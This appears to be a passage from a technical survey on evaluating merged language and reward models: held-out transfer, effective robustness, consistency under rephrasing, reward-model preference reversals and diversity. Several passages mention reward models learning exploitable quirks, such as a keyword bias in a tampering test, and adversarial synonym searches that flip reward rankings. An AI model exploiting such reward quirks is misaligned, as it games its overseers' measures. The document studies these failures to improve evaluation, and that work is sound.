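In the tampering test, every parent model learned the same quirk from one set of preference pairs. The quirk would have raised scores on more pairs from that set, so only data from another source could expose it. But data from another source can still resemble the training data in some respects, and a gain on it is evidence of transfer only in the respects that differ.

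Training and test data overlap most obviously when they share prompts. SALSA's test on UltraFeedback had this overlap, but its tests on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which Chegini and colleagues describe as out-of-distribution, did not. Even when the prompts are new, the responses can be familiar. A reward model trained on one chatbot's responses learns what that chatbot's successes and failures look like, and may do worse on responses by people or by another model. WARM's shifted test changed who wrote the summaries but kept the same task and labeller.

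The scorer can be familiar too. If a developer trains a policy to score well on a reward model and then tests it with the same reward model, a high score may only mean that the training worked. Data used for selection are also familiar, even if no parent model was trained on them.

### Rewarded soups and the familiar scorer

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study of merged policies, used new prompts with a familiar scorer. The researchers observed that people want different things from a model, so no single reward suits everyone. They trained one policy for each reward and interpolated between the policies' weights. This lets a developer choose the compromise after training, instead of following the usual approach of training a new policy for every weighting of the rewards.

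For text, they used LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and trained it with PPO on tasks such as summarising news and answering technical questions. Most tasks had two reward models. In news summaries, for example, one rewarded completeness and the other factual accuracy. The method relies on the hypothesis that, for every reward $R_k$ and every set of non-negative coefficients $\lambda_i$ that sum to one,

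$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

Results on test prompts supported the claim that the merge scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of its parents' scores. The merges also performed similarly to policies trained directly on mixtures of the two rewards, doing slightly worse on news and slightly better on Reddit posts.

These experiments show that merging can trade one known score against another with little compute. If a user's true preference is a weighted mixture of the two rewards, and the merges include all the best compromises, one of the merges is the best available policy for that user. The conclusion doesn't extend to preferences that neither reward captures. Suppose policy A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, B scores the reverse, and their midpoint scores 0.7 on both. A user who values the two equally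 seems to get 0.7 from the midpoint instead of 0.5 from A or B. But if both reward models overrate summaries that sound confident, part of the midpoint's 0.7 may come from a confident tone, and neither score would reveal it.

Rame and colleagues did check the news summaries with other scorers, measuring how predictable the text was to two separate language models and rating it with a classifier of news quality. The merged models scored between their parent models on these measures, which suggests that merging did not damage the text but gives no sign that it improved it.

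Their experiments with image captions come closer to a test of transfer. They trained one model to maximise BLEU-1, which counts the words in a caption that also appear in captions written by people, and another to maximise ROUGE, which puts more weight on how much of the human captions the model covers. Merges of the two models beat both originals on several metrics not used in training. However, those metrics also compare the caption with the same human captions, mostly by shared words, so they are similar to the training rewards. The method did worse with less compatible rewards. When the researchers added a detector of unsafe images to two aesthetic rewards for image generation, training directly on the mixture of rewards beat merging.

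### Holding out whole domains

A developer can avoid familiar prompts by keeping entire sources of text out of training. In *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) did this for two classification tasks. For emotion recognition, they trained one parent on each of five large datasets and tested on five smaller ones. For named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations, they trained on six kinds of text and tested on the CoNLL news dataset and on Twitter posts.

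They also introduced a merging method, RegMean. For each linear layer, it looks for the weights whose outputs are closest to each parent's outputs on that parent's own training data. If $X_i$ holds the inputs that reach the layer in parent $i$, and $W_i$ holds that parent's weights, the solution is

$$W = \Big(\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\,W_i$$

RegMean needs only the matrix $X_i^\top X_i$ from each parent's training data, so the parents' owners can keep the texts private. But its formula fits the merged model to the parents' outputs only on their training inputs. The table compares RegMean with the best single parent on familiar and held-out domains, for three base models. The parents in each merge all started with the same output layer.

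| Task and base model | Familiar: best parent | Familiar: RegMean | Held out: best parent | Held out: RegMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, RoBERTa-base | 23.98 | 38.73 | 30.06 | 22.75 |
| Emotion, T5-base | 34.19 | 40.32 | 37.54 | 39.58 |
| Emotion, DeBERTa-large | 33.86 | 38.31 | 31.10 | 16.40 |
| Names, RoBERTa-base, CoNLL | 88.46 | 85.68 | 80.24 | 78.27 |
| Names, RoBERTa-base, Twitter | 88.46 | 85.68 | 58.40 | 50.70 |
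| Names, DeBERTa-large, CoNLL | 84.82 | 85.51 | 83.33 | 80.43 |
| Names, DeBERTa-large, Twitter | 84.82 | 85.51 | 52.48 | 46.76 |

On emotion recognition with RoBERTa, the merged model scored almost 15 points higher than its best parent on familiar domains but 7 points lower on new ones. The familiar score is an average over all five training domains, and each parent had trained on only one of them, so the merge could win by doing passably on all five. No parent had trained on the held-out domains, and there one good parent did better than a merge that included weak ones.

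The only gain on held-out data in the table is 2 points, for T5. Plain averaging also beat the best T5 parent, by 1.2 points, so RegMean may account for less than half of the gain. The paper's introduction says the method generalises better than the best individual models "across several data collections", a much broader claim than these results support.

Jin and colleagues also ranked the parents by their scores on validation data from the held-out domains and added them to the merge one at a time. With RoBERTa, a merge of two parents beat the best single parent on emotion recognition. This method is useful to a developer who has some data from the new domain, but it uses data from the held-out domains to select the parents.

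Broad coverage can also be mistaken for transfer when a developer averages several benchmarks. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MetaGPT*, merged a general, a mathematics and a coding version of Llama 2 7B. Their method sets each task vector's coefficient to its share of the total squared length,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert^2}{\sum_k\lVert\theta_k-\theta_0\rVert^2}$$

which requires no data at all, so a lucky search over coefficients can't explain the result. On six benchmarks for the parents' skills, the merge averaged 31.5% and the best parent 28.3%. Taking the best parent separately for each benchmark, though, gives an average of 32.4%, and on four of the six benchmarks that parent beat the merge. The merge offers most of three models' skills in one model, which is a good reason to use it, but these figures are evidence of retention.

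### Requiring skills to be combined

A harder test uses tasks that no parent learned but that several of them learned in part. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) argue in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* that handling such tasks is the more realistic reason to merge. If a merged model does no better than its parents on their own tasks, its main advantage there is saving storage, since a user could run the right parent instead.

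Their image test used a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, sketches and clip art. They fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of 24 object categories, such as fruit or birds, using only one style per category. They then tested the merged models on every category in its other five styles, giving 120 new combinations. For example, a merge of copies fine-tuned on sketches of fruit and photographs of birds might be tested on photographs of fruit.

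The language test worked the same way with five tasks and five languages. The parents, all from one multilingual model, each learned one task in one language: answering questions in English, judging whether one sentence follows from another in Arabic, summarising in Thai, telling word senses apart in German, and deciding whether a text answers a question in Korean. The new combinations included summarising in Arabic. The researchers chose dissimilar tasks so that a parent could not pick up a language skill from a similar task.

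The table shows some of the results. Fisher merging takes a weighted average of the parent models' parameters, in which a parent's value for a parameter has more influence if that parent's predictions depend strongly on it.

| Average score | Images: familiar | Images: new combinations | Languages: familiar | Languages: new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
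| Plain average | 63.2 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
| RegMean | 66.2 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| Joint training on all data | 78.6 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 18.8 |

For images, merges that scored higher on familiar combinations also tended to score higher on new ones, though the gain over the base model was only about 2 points. For languages, the relationship was reversed. RegMean doubled the base model's score on familiar combinations but scored 4 points below it on new ones, where most other merges also fell below the base model. Fisher merging had the lowest score of the merges on familiar combinations, barely above the base model, but gained 5 points on new ones.

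The base model, CLIP, already classified 59.4% of the images in the new combinations correctly, so a merge that scores 61.5% has learned to combine skills in at most a small share of cases. Joint training beat every merge by at least 12 points on familiar images but did worse than the unmodified base model on new ones. Merging may therefore transfer better than joint training partly because it changes the base model less.

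Tam and colleagues compare the merged models with the base model, with joint training, and with models trained on the new combinations themselves. They do not compare the merged models with their parents on the new combinations, so their results can show that a merged model improved on the base model, but not whether it beat its best parent.

The researchers also varied the number of parents from 2 to 24. With more parents, scores on familiar tasks fell and scores on new combinations rose, and both levelled off at around ten parents. The researchers suggest that additional parents interfere with each other's tasks but widen the range of skills available to the merged model.

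They conclude that developers can safely tune a merge on familiar data, because the best settings for familiar and new combinations tended to agree. One of their own sweeps is a counterexample. In the language test, TIES got its highest score on familiar combinations, 50.0, with a merging coefficient of 1, but scored 20.0 on new ones. With a coefficient of 0.1, it scored 47.0 on familiar combinations and 26.1 on new ones. Tuning on familiar data would have gained 3 points on familiar combinations and lost about 6 on new ones. This result is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives TIES 17.5 on new combinations, lower than any value in the sweep.

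### Holding out a preference dataset

For preferences, the closest thing to a held-out domain is a dataset with its own prompts, responses and labellers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used six such datasets, three on helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on the other two in its group, without using any data from those two for training or tuning.

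Le and colleagues study weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. Researchers use it to investigate how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, learned from the dataset's own labels for half of the training pairs. It then labelled the other half for a strong student with 8 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment with Llama and Qwen models.

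Let $A_w(S,T)$ be the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a weak teacher trained on dataset $S$, and let $A_m(S,T)$ be the accuracy of its student. The study uses three measures:

$$\text{raw gain} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{out-of-distribution gain} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{out-of-distribution gain} - \max\big(0,\;A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

The last measure subtracts any loss on the source dataset, so a student can't score well on new data by becoming much worse at what it was trained to do. The table gives the accuracies of the Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3.

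| Accuracy, % | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Ordinary student | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Student with confidence term | 71.91 | 61.02 | 71.53 |
| SEAM student | 58.36 | 62.91 | 70.14 |
| ANCHOR student | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Strong model with original labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

The confidence term discourages the student from copying its teacher's doubtful labels. SEAM has the strong model write reasons for each label before the weak model decides. On Anthropic Helpful, the SEAM student beat the teacher by 9.95 points, but it lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −5.72. A developer who needed the reward model only for data like Anthropic Helpful would still prefer SEAM.

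ANCHOR is the researchers' own method. During training, it compares the student's internal activations for each response with those of a frozen copy of the original strong model, and adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ is the mean squared difference in the last layer, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The idea is that the original model already represents much of what distinguishes good responses from bad ones, and training on a single dataset can overwrite it. The penalty makes training about 14% slower. Le and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on source data and kept it fixed for all datasets and both model families, so they did not tune it to the data used to test transfer.

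ANCHOR had the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Averaged over all the experiments, its accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training by 1.1 points on source datasets and 0.9 points on new ones. Since the two gains are about equal, ANCHOR seems to make the reward model somewhat better everywhere rather than especially good at transfer.

The average also shows less failure than the study's title suggests. The ordinary student beat its teacher on the new dataset in 22 of the 24 combinations of source, target and model family. Its average lead was 2.4 points on new datasets, compared with 1.2 on the source datasets. The student therefore kept its lead on new data, though both its accuracy and the teacher's dropped in many cases.

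Weak labels explain little of that drop. On new datasets, ordinary students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than strong models trained on the target dataset's own labels. Strong models trained on the source dataset's original labels were 5.2 points less accurate than the same baseline, so the weak labels account for only 1.2 points. In the table, for example, the strong model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels scores 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.64% for a strong model trained on that dataset. Neither better labels of the same kind nor averaging away label noise would close this gap.

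The datasets differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the study which difference hurts performance. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The preferences in both datasets come from people, whereas those in UltraFeedback are based on GPT-4's ratings.

The held-out datasets share a length pattern with the familiar data. The preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets, and it tends to be the shorter one in all three harmlessness datasets. Always picking the longer response would get about 59% on Anthropic Helpful, well above the weak teacher's 52.96%, so a student could gain several points there by relying more on length. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is preferred and pairs where the shorter one is preferred would show how much of a gain comes from length.

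### Applying the protocol to merges

Le and colleagues tested moving a single fine-tuned student part of the way back to its base model, a simpler operation that resembles merging. They did not merge models with different training. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, keeping 75% of the fine-tuning change raised accuracy by 2.7 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.5 on UltraFeedback, but lowered it by 0.3 on HelpSteer3. For Qwen on the same data, and for Llama on RAIL, the same step lowered accuracy on the source dataset and both new datasets. Keeping only 25% of the change reduced the first student's accuracy to 52%, little better than guessing. Moving towards the base model, as plain averaging does, can therefore help reward models transfer to new data, but not reliably.

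To test a merge, a developer could replace the weak teacher with the best parent and the student with the merged model. With three helpfulness datasets, the developer trains one parent on each of two, merges them, and tests on the third. Rotating the datasets gives three tests, and the harmlessness group gives three more. In each test, the main result is

$$\text{transfer lead} = A_{\text{merge}}(T) - A_{\text{parent}}(T)$$

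for the parent that did best on validation data from the two source datasets. The pooled-data baseline here is a single model trained on both sources. The parents should begin with the same output layer. In Jin and colleagues' emotion test, giving RoBERTa parents different ones lowered RegMean's held-out score from 22.75 to 15.53.

Unlike WARM's parent models, parents trained on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback would have partly different quirks, and testing on the third dataset would show whether averaging the parents had reduced those quirks. The test sets have between about 900 and 2,300 pairs. If two models prefer different responses on a fifth of 900 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Detecting gains of the size common in merging would therefore require repeated runs and an average over all six tests.

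### Effective robustness

Even a clear lead on held-out data can have two causes. The merge may be a better model in general, which usually helps on new data as well, or it may lose less than other models when the data change. Effective robustness separates the two. A researcher takes a range of existing models, plots their out-of-distribution scores against their in-distribution scores, and fits a line $f$. For a new model,

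$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{OOD}_{\text{observed}} - f(\text{ID})$$

Suppose that earlier models follow $\text{OOD} = 0.8 \times \text{ID} + 4$, where ID is the score on familiar data and OOD is the score on new data. A parent model scores 70 on familiar data and 60 on new data, as the formula predicts. A merged model that scores 74 on familiar data should score $0.8 \times 74 + 4 = 63.2$ on new data. If it scores 63, it has gained 3 points over the parent, but its effective robustness is $63 - 63.2 = -0.2$, so the gain is about what the formula predicts from its higher score on familiar data. If it scored 66, its effective robustness would be 2.8.

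A developer choosing a model to deploy cares about the 3 points, whatever their cause. The claim that merging makes models robust depends on the second figure, which has to be large compared with how far ordinary models usually fall from the line. In the main model soups experiment, the uniform soup did slightly worse than the best parent on ImageNet but better on the shifted images, which no rising line could explain. However, parents with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy differed on the shifted images by about as much as the soup gained there.

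A straight line can't hold over the whole range of scores. On preference pairs, it must pass through 50% on both datasets, because a reward model that guesses gets 50% on every dataset, but the line in the example predicts 44% for that model. The fit also depends on the models used. The parents of a merge often have nearly equal scores, so a line through them has an almost arbitrary slope. Earlier checkpoints and weaker models give a wider range of scores, as long as they are not themselves merges.

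A line that fits one kind of model may not fit another. In Tam and colleagues' image test, a line through the base model and the RegMean merge rises by about 0.4 points on new combinations for each point gained on familiar ones. That line predicts a score of about 66% on new combinations for the jointly trained model, which scored 55%. In their language test, the line for most merges would slope downwards, so a merge could have high effective robustness because it did badly on familiar tasks.

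We can roughly check the linear fit on preference data using the accuracies in Le and colleagues' study. Among the six Llama reward models trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on UltraFeedback correlates with accuracy on HelpSteer3 at 0.96, or 0.93 without the outlier SEAM. Among the six trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates with accuracy on Anthropic Helpful at −0.36, or 0.29 without SEAM. Accuracy on familiar data therefore predicts accuracy on new data well for the models trained on UltraFeedback but hardly at all for those trained on HelpSteer3, although all three datasets are meant to measure helpfulness.

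For the first case we can calculate an effective robustness. The ANCHOR student trained on UltraFeedback scores 70.5% on HelpSteer3, 6 points more than its teacher. A line fitted to the other five models predicts 70.8% from its UltraFeedback accuracy, so its effective robustness is −0.3. Leaving out SEAM makes the line steeper and lowers the figure to −2.7. Five models are too few to tell which estimate is more accurate, but in both, ANCHOR scores no higher on HelpSteer3 than its higher UltraFeedback accuracy predicts. For the second case the calculation would be meaningless, and a developer would have to report only the lead on new data.

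## Testing whether behaviour stays consistent when the context varies

A merged model that does well on new data may still answer the same question differently when a user rephrases it. Song and Zheng describe the usual merging pipeline as ending with an evaluation on all the parent models' tasks. That evaluation would not reveal this inconsistency. Measuring consistency requires several variants of each test item.

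### Building context variants

Suppose the item is "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin?" A good response warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist. The table shows eight ways of changing the context, each with a case where the right behaviour would also change. The system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts.

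| Change | Example | When the right behaviour changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Is ibuprofen all right for someone who takes warfarin?" | The new wording names a different drug |
| Answer order | Offer "safe" and "risky" as options, in either order | One option refers to "the answer above" |
| Format | Ask for a table instead of a paragraph | The format leaves no room for a warning |
| System prompt | Introduce the model as a travel assistant | The instructions forbid medical advice |
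| User persona | The user mentions being a teacher | The user is a pharmacist who needs technical detail |
| Language | Ask in Thai | The translation confuses two drugs |
| Later turn | Ask after ten messages about a holiday | The user has said that a doctor stopped the warfarin |
| Tool use | Tell an agent to order ibuprofen for a customer whose record lists warfarin | The record shows that a doctor approved both |

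Changing one feature at a time shows which one causes a problem. Two versions of each of the eight features would make 256 combinations per item, so a developer can test only a sample of them.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts paraphrases into six families, including changes in word forms, vocabulary, sentence structure and discourse, and tests their effect on five models across 120 tasks. Adapting the prompts with particular types of paraphrase gave median gains of 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 5.5% for Llama 3 8B, which are larger than many gains from merging. If a developer refines the prompts while working on a merge and then tests the parent models on the same prompts, the merged model could outscore them because the prompts suit it better, even if it is no more capable.

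### Checking that the right behaviour is the same

If a change in context alters what the user needs, a model should respond differently, so the developer has to check the variants before testing any model. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models decide what to protect, gives an example of this check for reworded prompts. One language model rewrote each of 285 prompts without answering it, and two others independently compared each rewrite with the original. The final comparison used 262 prompts, so about 8% dropped out. According to the paper, the results support robustness only to the rewrites tested.

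Judges can check a reworded prompt by comparing its meaning with the original's. This doesn't work for variants that add a persona or an earlier turn, because they change the information in the prompt on purpose. For these variants, the developer can show graders each prompt without any responses, ask what an acceptable response must do, and keep the variant only if the requirements match the original's. RMGAP's prompts would fail this check because they are designed to change how formal or technical the response should be.

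The effect of a change to the prompt also depends on where it is made. *Mixup Model Merge* tests merged models on prompts with typing errors, replaced words and added irrelevant sentences. In one of its datasets, the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A typing error in that sentence could make it ungrammatical and so change the correct answer, whereas a typing error in the instructions would not.

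### Measuring agreement and acceptable behaviour

Let $b_{iv}$ be the behaviour on variant $v$ of item $i$, sorted into categories such as "warns", "refuses" and "calls it safe". Let $a_{iv}$ be 1 if that behaviour is acceptable and 0 if not. With $n$ items and $V$ variants of each, pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of variants that get the same behaviour:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2}{V(V-1)}\sum_{v<w}\mathbf{1}[b_{iv}=b_{iw}]$$

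The second measure is the share of items that the model handles acceptably in every variant:

$$\text{all-variant share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{v=1}^{V}a_{iv}$$

Suppose responses are classed only as acceptable or unacceptable, and a parent model's response to each variant has an independent 80% chance of being acceptable. Two of its responses then fall in the same category in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. Suppose also that a merged model gives the same category of response to every variant of an item, but responds acceptably on only 70% of items. With five variants of each item, the two models compare as follows:

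| | Parent | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable on a single variant | 80% | 70% |
| Pairwise agreement | 68% | 100% |
| Acceptable in all five variants | 33% | 70% |
| Acceptable in at least one of five | 99.97% | 70% |

The merged model is perfectly consistent, but the parent is better for a user who asks only once or who can rephrase a legitimate question until the answer is useful. For harmful requests, the third row matters more because a persistent user needs only one unacceptable response, and the merged model does much better on that row.

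Real models fall between these extremes, since some items are easy in any wording. If $p_i$ is the chance of an acceptable response to a random variant of item $i$, the expected agreement between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is

$$1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)$$

A parent that always handles 60% of items well and has an even chance on the rest still averages 80%, but its agreement is 80% and its all-variant share is 61%. Agreement also rises automatically with the average. A model that responds acceptably 90% of the time, again independently across variants, gives matching results on 82% of pairs. A merge that gains accuracy will therefore usually gain agreement, even if it is no less sensitive to wording.

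According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the interaction between phrasing and the particular example accounts for 54% of per-example variability on average, and for over 70% on some tasks. A phrasing that helps with one example hurts with another, and the two effects partly cancel in the average. The paper's training methods use the conflict-reducing steps of TIES and DARE to combine gradients (the weight changes computed during training) from different phrasings. These methods nearly halved per-example variance in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. They combine gradients during training, so the result does not show that merging finished models would have the same effect.

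When a model samples its words at random, it can respond differently to an identical prompt, so some disagreement has nothing to do with context. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured this for 42 models, using 30 queries in five versions each and 20 responses to every version. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to an original and its paraphrases, which means that repeating the prompt produced most of the variation seen with paraphrases. The developer should therefore repeat the original prompt, for the merge and for each parent, and count only the extra disagreement that the variants cause.

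The margin of error depends mainly on the number of items. If results on variants of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, 800 responses from 100 items with eight variants each provide about as much information as 178 independent responses. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* accounts for this by treating each family of related prompts as one unit when it calculates intervals.

### A merge designed for consistency

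Researchers at the bank Capital One merged language models specifically to reduce such inconsistency. *Harmonizing Diverse Models* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that retrieves documents and has a language model answer questions from them. In one example, whether the model answered a query about the Vietnamese cricket team or replied that the documents did not contain the answer depended on whether the query had a question mark.

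They had 2,738 queries with answers by experts, and used 1,421 for training and 1,317 for testing. They then made three kinds of variant: changes to "how to" and "how do" phrasings, changes to articles and to singular and plural nouns, and paraphrases by a larger Llama model. They trained one parent on each kind. A triplet loss, added to the usual training objective, pushed the model to represent a query $A$ closer to a similar query $P$ than to a dissimilar one $N$, by at least a margin $m$:

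$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(A,P) - d(A,N) + m\big)$$

The merge extends DARE and TIES by giving each parent a separate weight in every layer. For each layer, Peng and colleagues calculated how similar each parent's activations were for different queries, and measured the distance $d_k$ between parent $k$'s pattern and that of a separate model trained to recognise similar sentences. Parents closer to this reference get more weight:

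$$r_k = \frac{\max_j d_j - d_k}{\sum_l(\max_j d_j - d_l)}, \qquad w_k = \operatorname{logistic}(a\,r_k + b), \qquad \theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k w_k\tau_k$$

For example, three parents with distances of 2, 3 and 5 have $r$ values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0, their weights are 0.77, 0.69 and 0.50. Even the worst parent gets a large weight, and the weights add up to almost 2, so the merge can end up further from the base model than an average would.

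Peng and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the responses to 1,579 test variants with the responses to the original queries. They counted exact matches and also pairs whose word overlap exceeded a threshold, which they call response similarity. They measured accuracy by overlap with the experts' answers, using ROUGE. The table shows all three measures as percentages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE | Exact match | Similar | Gemma 3 12B: ROUGE | Exact match | Similar |
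|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.2 | 10.5 | 28.0 | 46.9 | 6.8 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned without variants | 54.6 | 18.2 | 35.3 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 40.4 |
| "How to" parent | 54.9 | 22.5 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 43.6 |
| Paraphrase parent | 53.3 | 23.7 | 39.7 | 49.7 | 26.7 | 42.6 |
| Article and plural parent | 53.6 | 21.1 | 36.9 | 51.3 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| One model, all the data | 52.0 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 47.3 |
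| Merged model | 53.8 | 25.2 | 41.3 | 53.6 | 29.3 | 46.7 |

The paper's headline result is a 47.5% relative improvement in response similarity for the merged Llama model, from 28.0% to 41.3%. Fine-tuning without variants accounts for more than half of that rise, and the paraphrase parent alone reached 39.7%. The merged models scored higher than their best parents by 1.6 points for Llama and 3.1 points for Gemma.

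The study compares the merge with a model trained on the pooled data, which is unusual in work on merging. For Llama, the merge scored higher by only 0.1 points on exact matches, or about two of the 1,579 variants, and by 1.4 points on response similarity. If the two models' results differ on a fifth of the variants, the 1.4-point lead has a standard error of at least 1.1 points. For Gemma, the pooled-data model was more consistent on both measures. But the merge had higher ROUGE scores, by 1.8 points for Llama and 4.8 for Gemma. The better argument for this merge is therefore that its answers are more accurate and similarly consistent.

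Peng and colleagues did not test a plain average or ordinary DARE with TIES on the same parent models, so how much the layer weights contributed is unknown. They also made the training and test variants by the same methods, so the merged model was tested only on kinds of change used in training. Leaving one kind out of training, such as the missing question mark, would test whether consistency carries over to new kinds. The paper gives the sizes of the three training sets as 150, 1,421 and 952 variants in one place and as 176, 912 and 491 in another, and the second set of figures also describes the test set. This is probably a mistake in the reporting, but if the models had trained on the test variants, the consistency scores would be too high.

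The study reports accuracy and consistency separately, so it does not show how often both versions of a query got a correct answer. A model that always replied that the documents did not contain the answer would score 100% on consistency.

### Paraphrased reasoning

Variation can also occur inside a model's own response. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness by altering the reasoning and measuring how much the probability of the original answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, replaced it with meaningless symbols, inserted a mistake, or paraphrased the first part and let the model continue.

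After the first three alterations, the answer should change if the model relied on its reasoning, so a higher score is better. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so the best score is zero. The researchers used DPO to train a separate parent model for each measure, then merged the parents in pairs with task arithmetic. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

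| | Cut short | Mistake | Symbols | Paraphrase (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| "Cut short" parent | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| "Mistake" parent | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| "Symbols" parent | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Merge of "cut short" and "symbols" | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |
| Merge of "mistake" and "symbols" | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.266 | −0.060 |

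The merge of the "cut short" and "symbols" parents more than doubled both parents' scores on the measures they were trained for, but its score under paraphrasing moved further from zero than either parent's. The pattern holds across the study's three base models. On the first three measures, 50 of the 54 scores were better than the starting model's, but all 18 merges did worse than their starting model under paraphrasing.

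Sun and colleagues suggest that models score higher on the first three measures if they are sensitive to changes in the reasoning, and higher on the fourth if they are stable. Merging may have made the models more sensitive to their reasoning in general, including its wording. Alternatively, adding two task vectors may simply have moved the model further from its starting point. Scaling up a single parent's task vector to the length of the combined vector would help distinguish these explanations.

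The losses are small, with average shifts of 2 to 7 percentage points for the merges. However, the averages keep the sign of each shift, so a rise on one question cancels a fall on another. A model whose probabilities swung by 30 points in both directions could score zero. The average absolute shift would measure consistency better.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, argues that no single measure is enough to evaluate explanations across all tasks. Averaging the study's four scores would have hidden the only one that got worse.

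### Reward models that reverse their preferences

Reward models can be inconsistent too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a preference pair if a change that preserves the meaning reverses its ranking:

$$r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-) \quad\text{but}\quad r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}^+) < r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}^-)$$

where the tilde marks the changed prompt and responses. The definition also requires that people would still prefer the same response after the change. One of the paper's methods finds the words that most affect each score and has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, repeating this until the ranking reverses. Another adds a warning to the better response and a phrase such as "helpful and safe" to the worse one. That may break the definition's own condition, because a person could reasonably think less of a good answer with a false warning attached.

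The researchers kept only the changes that reversed a ranking, so the 0% accuracy they report on changed pairs follows from that selection and does not measure how often reversals occur. To compare a merged reward model with its parents, a developer needs the rate of reversals on a fixed set of variants. A search for damaging synonyms should run separately against each model, with the same number of attempts, since synonyms chosen to mislead a parent may fail to mislead the merged model only because they were not chosen for it.

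Models' rates are also hard to compare if each covers only the pairs that the model ranked correctly at first, because a more accurate model is then tested on more of the difficult pairs. Measuring the share of all pairs that a model ranks correctly in every version avoids this problem. It also guards against rewarding a stable bias, such as WARM's preference for the keyword in the tampering test.

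### Reporting diversity beside consistency

When a user asks for story ideas, ten nearly identical responses are a fault. A merge can raise its consistency score by losing variety, so developers should report both. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, measured variety among $M = 10$ responses to the same prompt in two ways:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{lex}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{BLEU}(y_m;\text{the other responses})$$

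$$\text{Div}_{\text{sem}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<k}\big(1-\cos(e(y_m),e(y_k))\big)$$

BLEU counts shared sequences of words, so the first formula measures how varied the wording is. In the second, $e(y)$ is a vector that represents a response's meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

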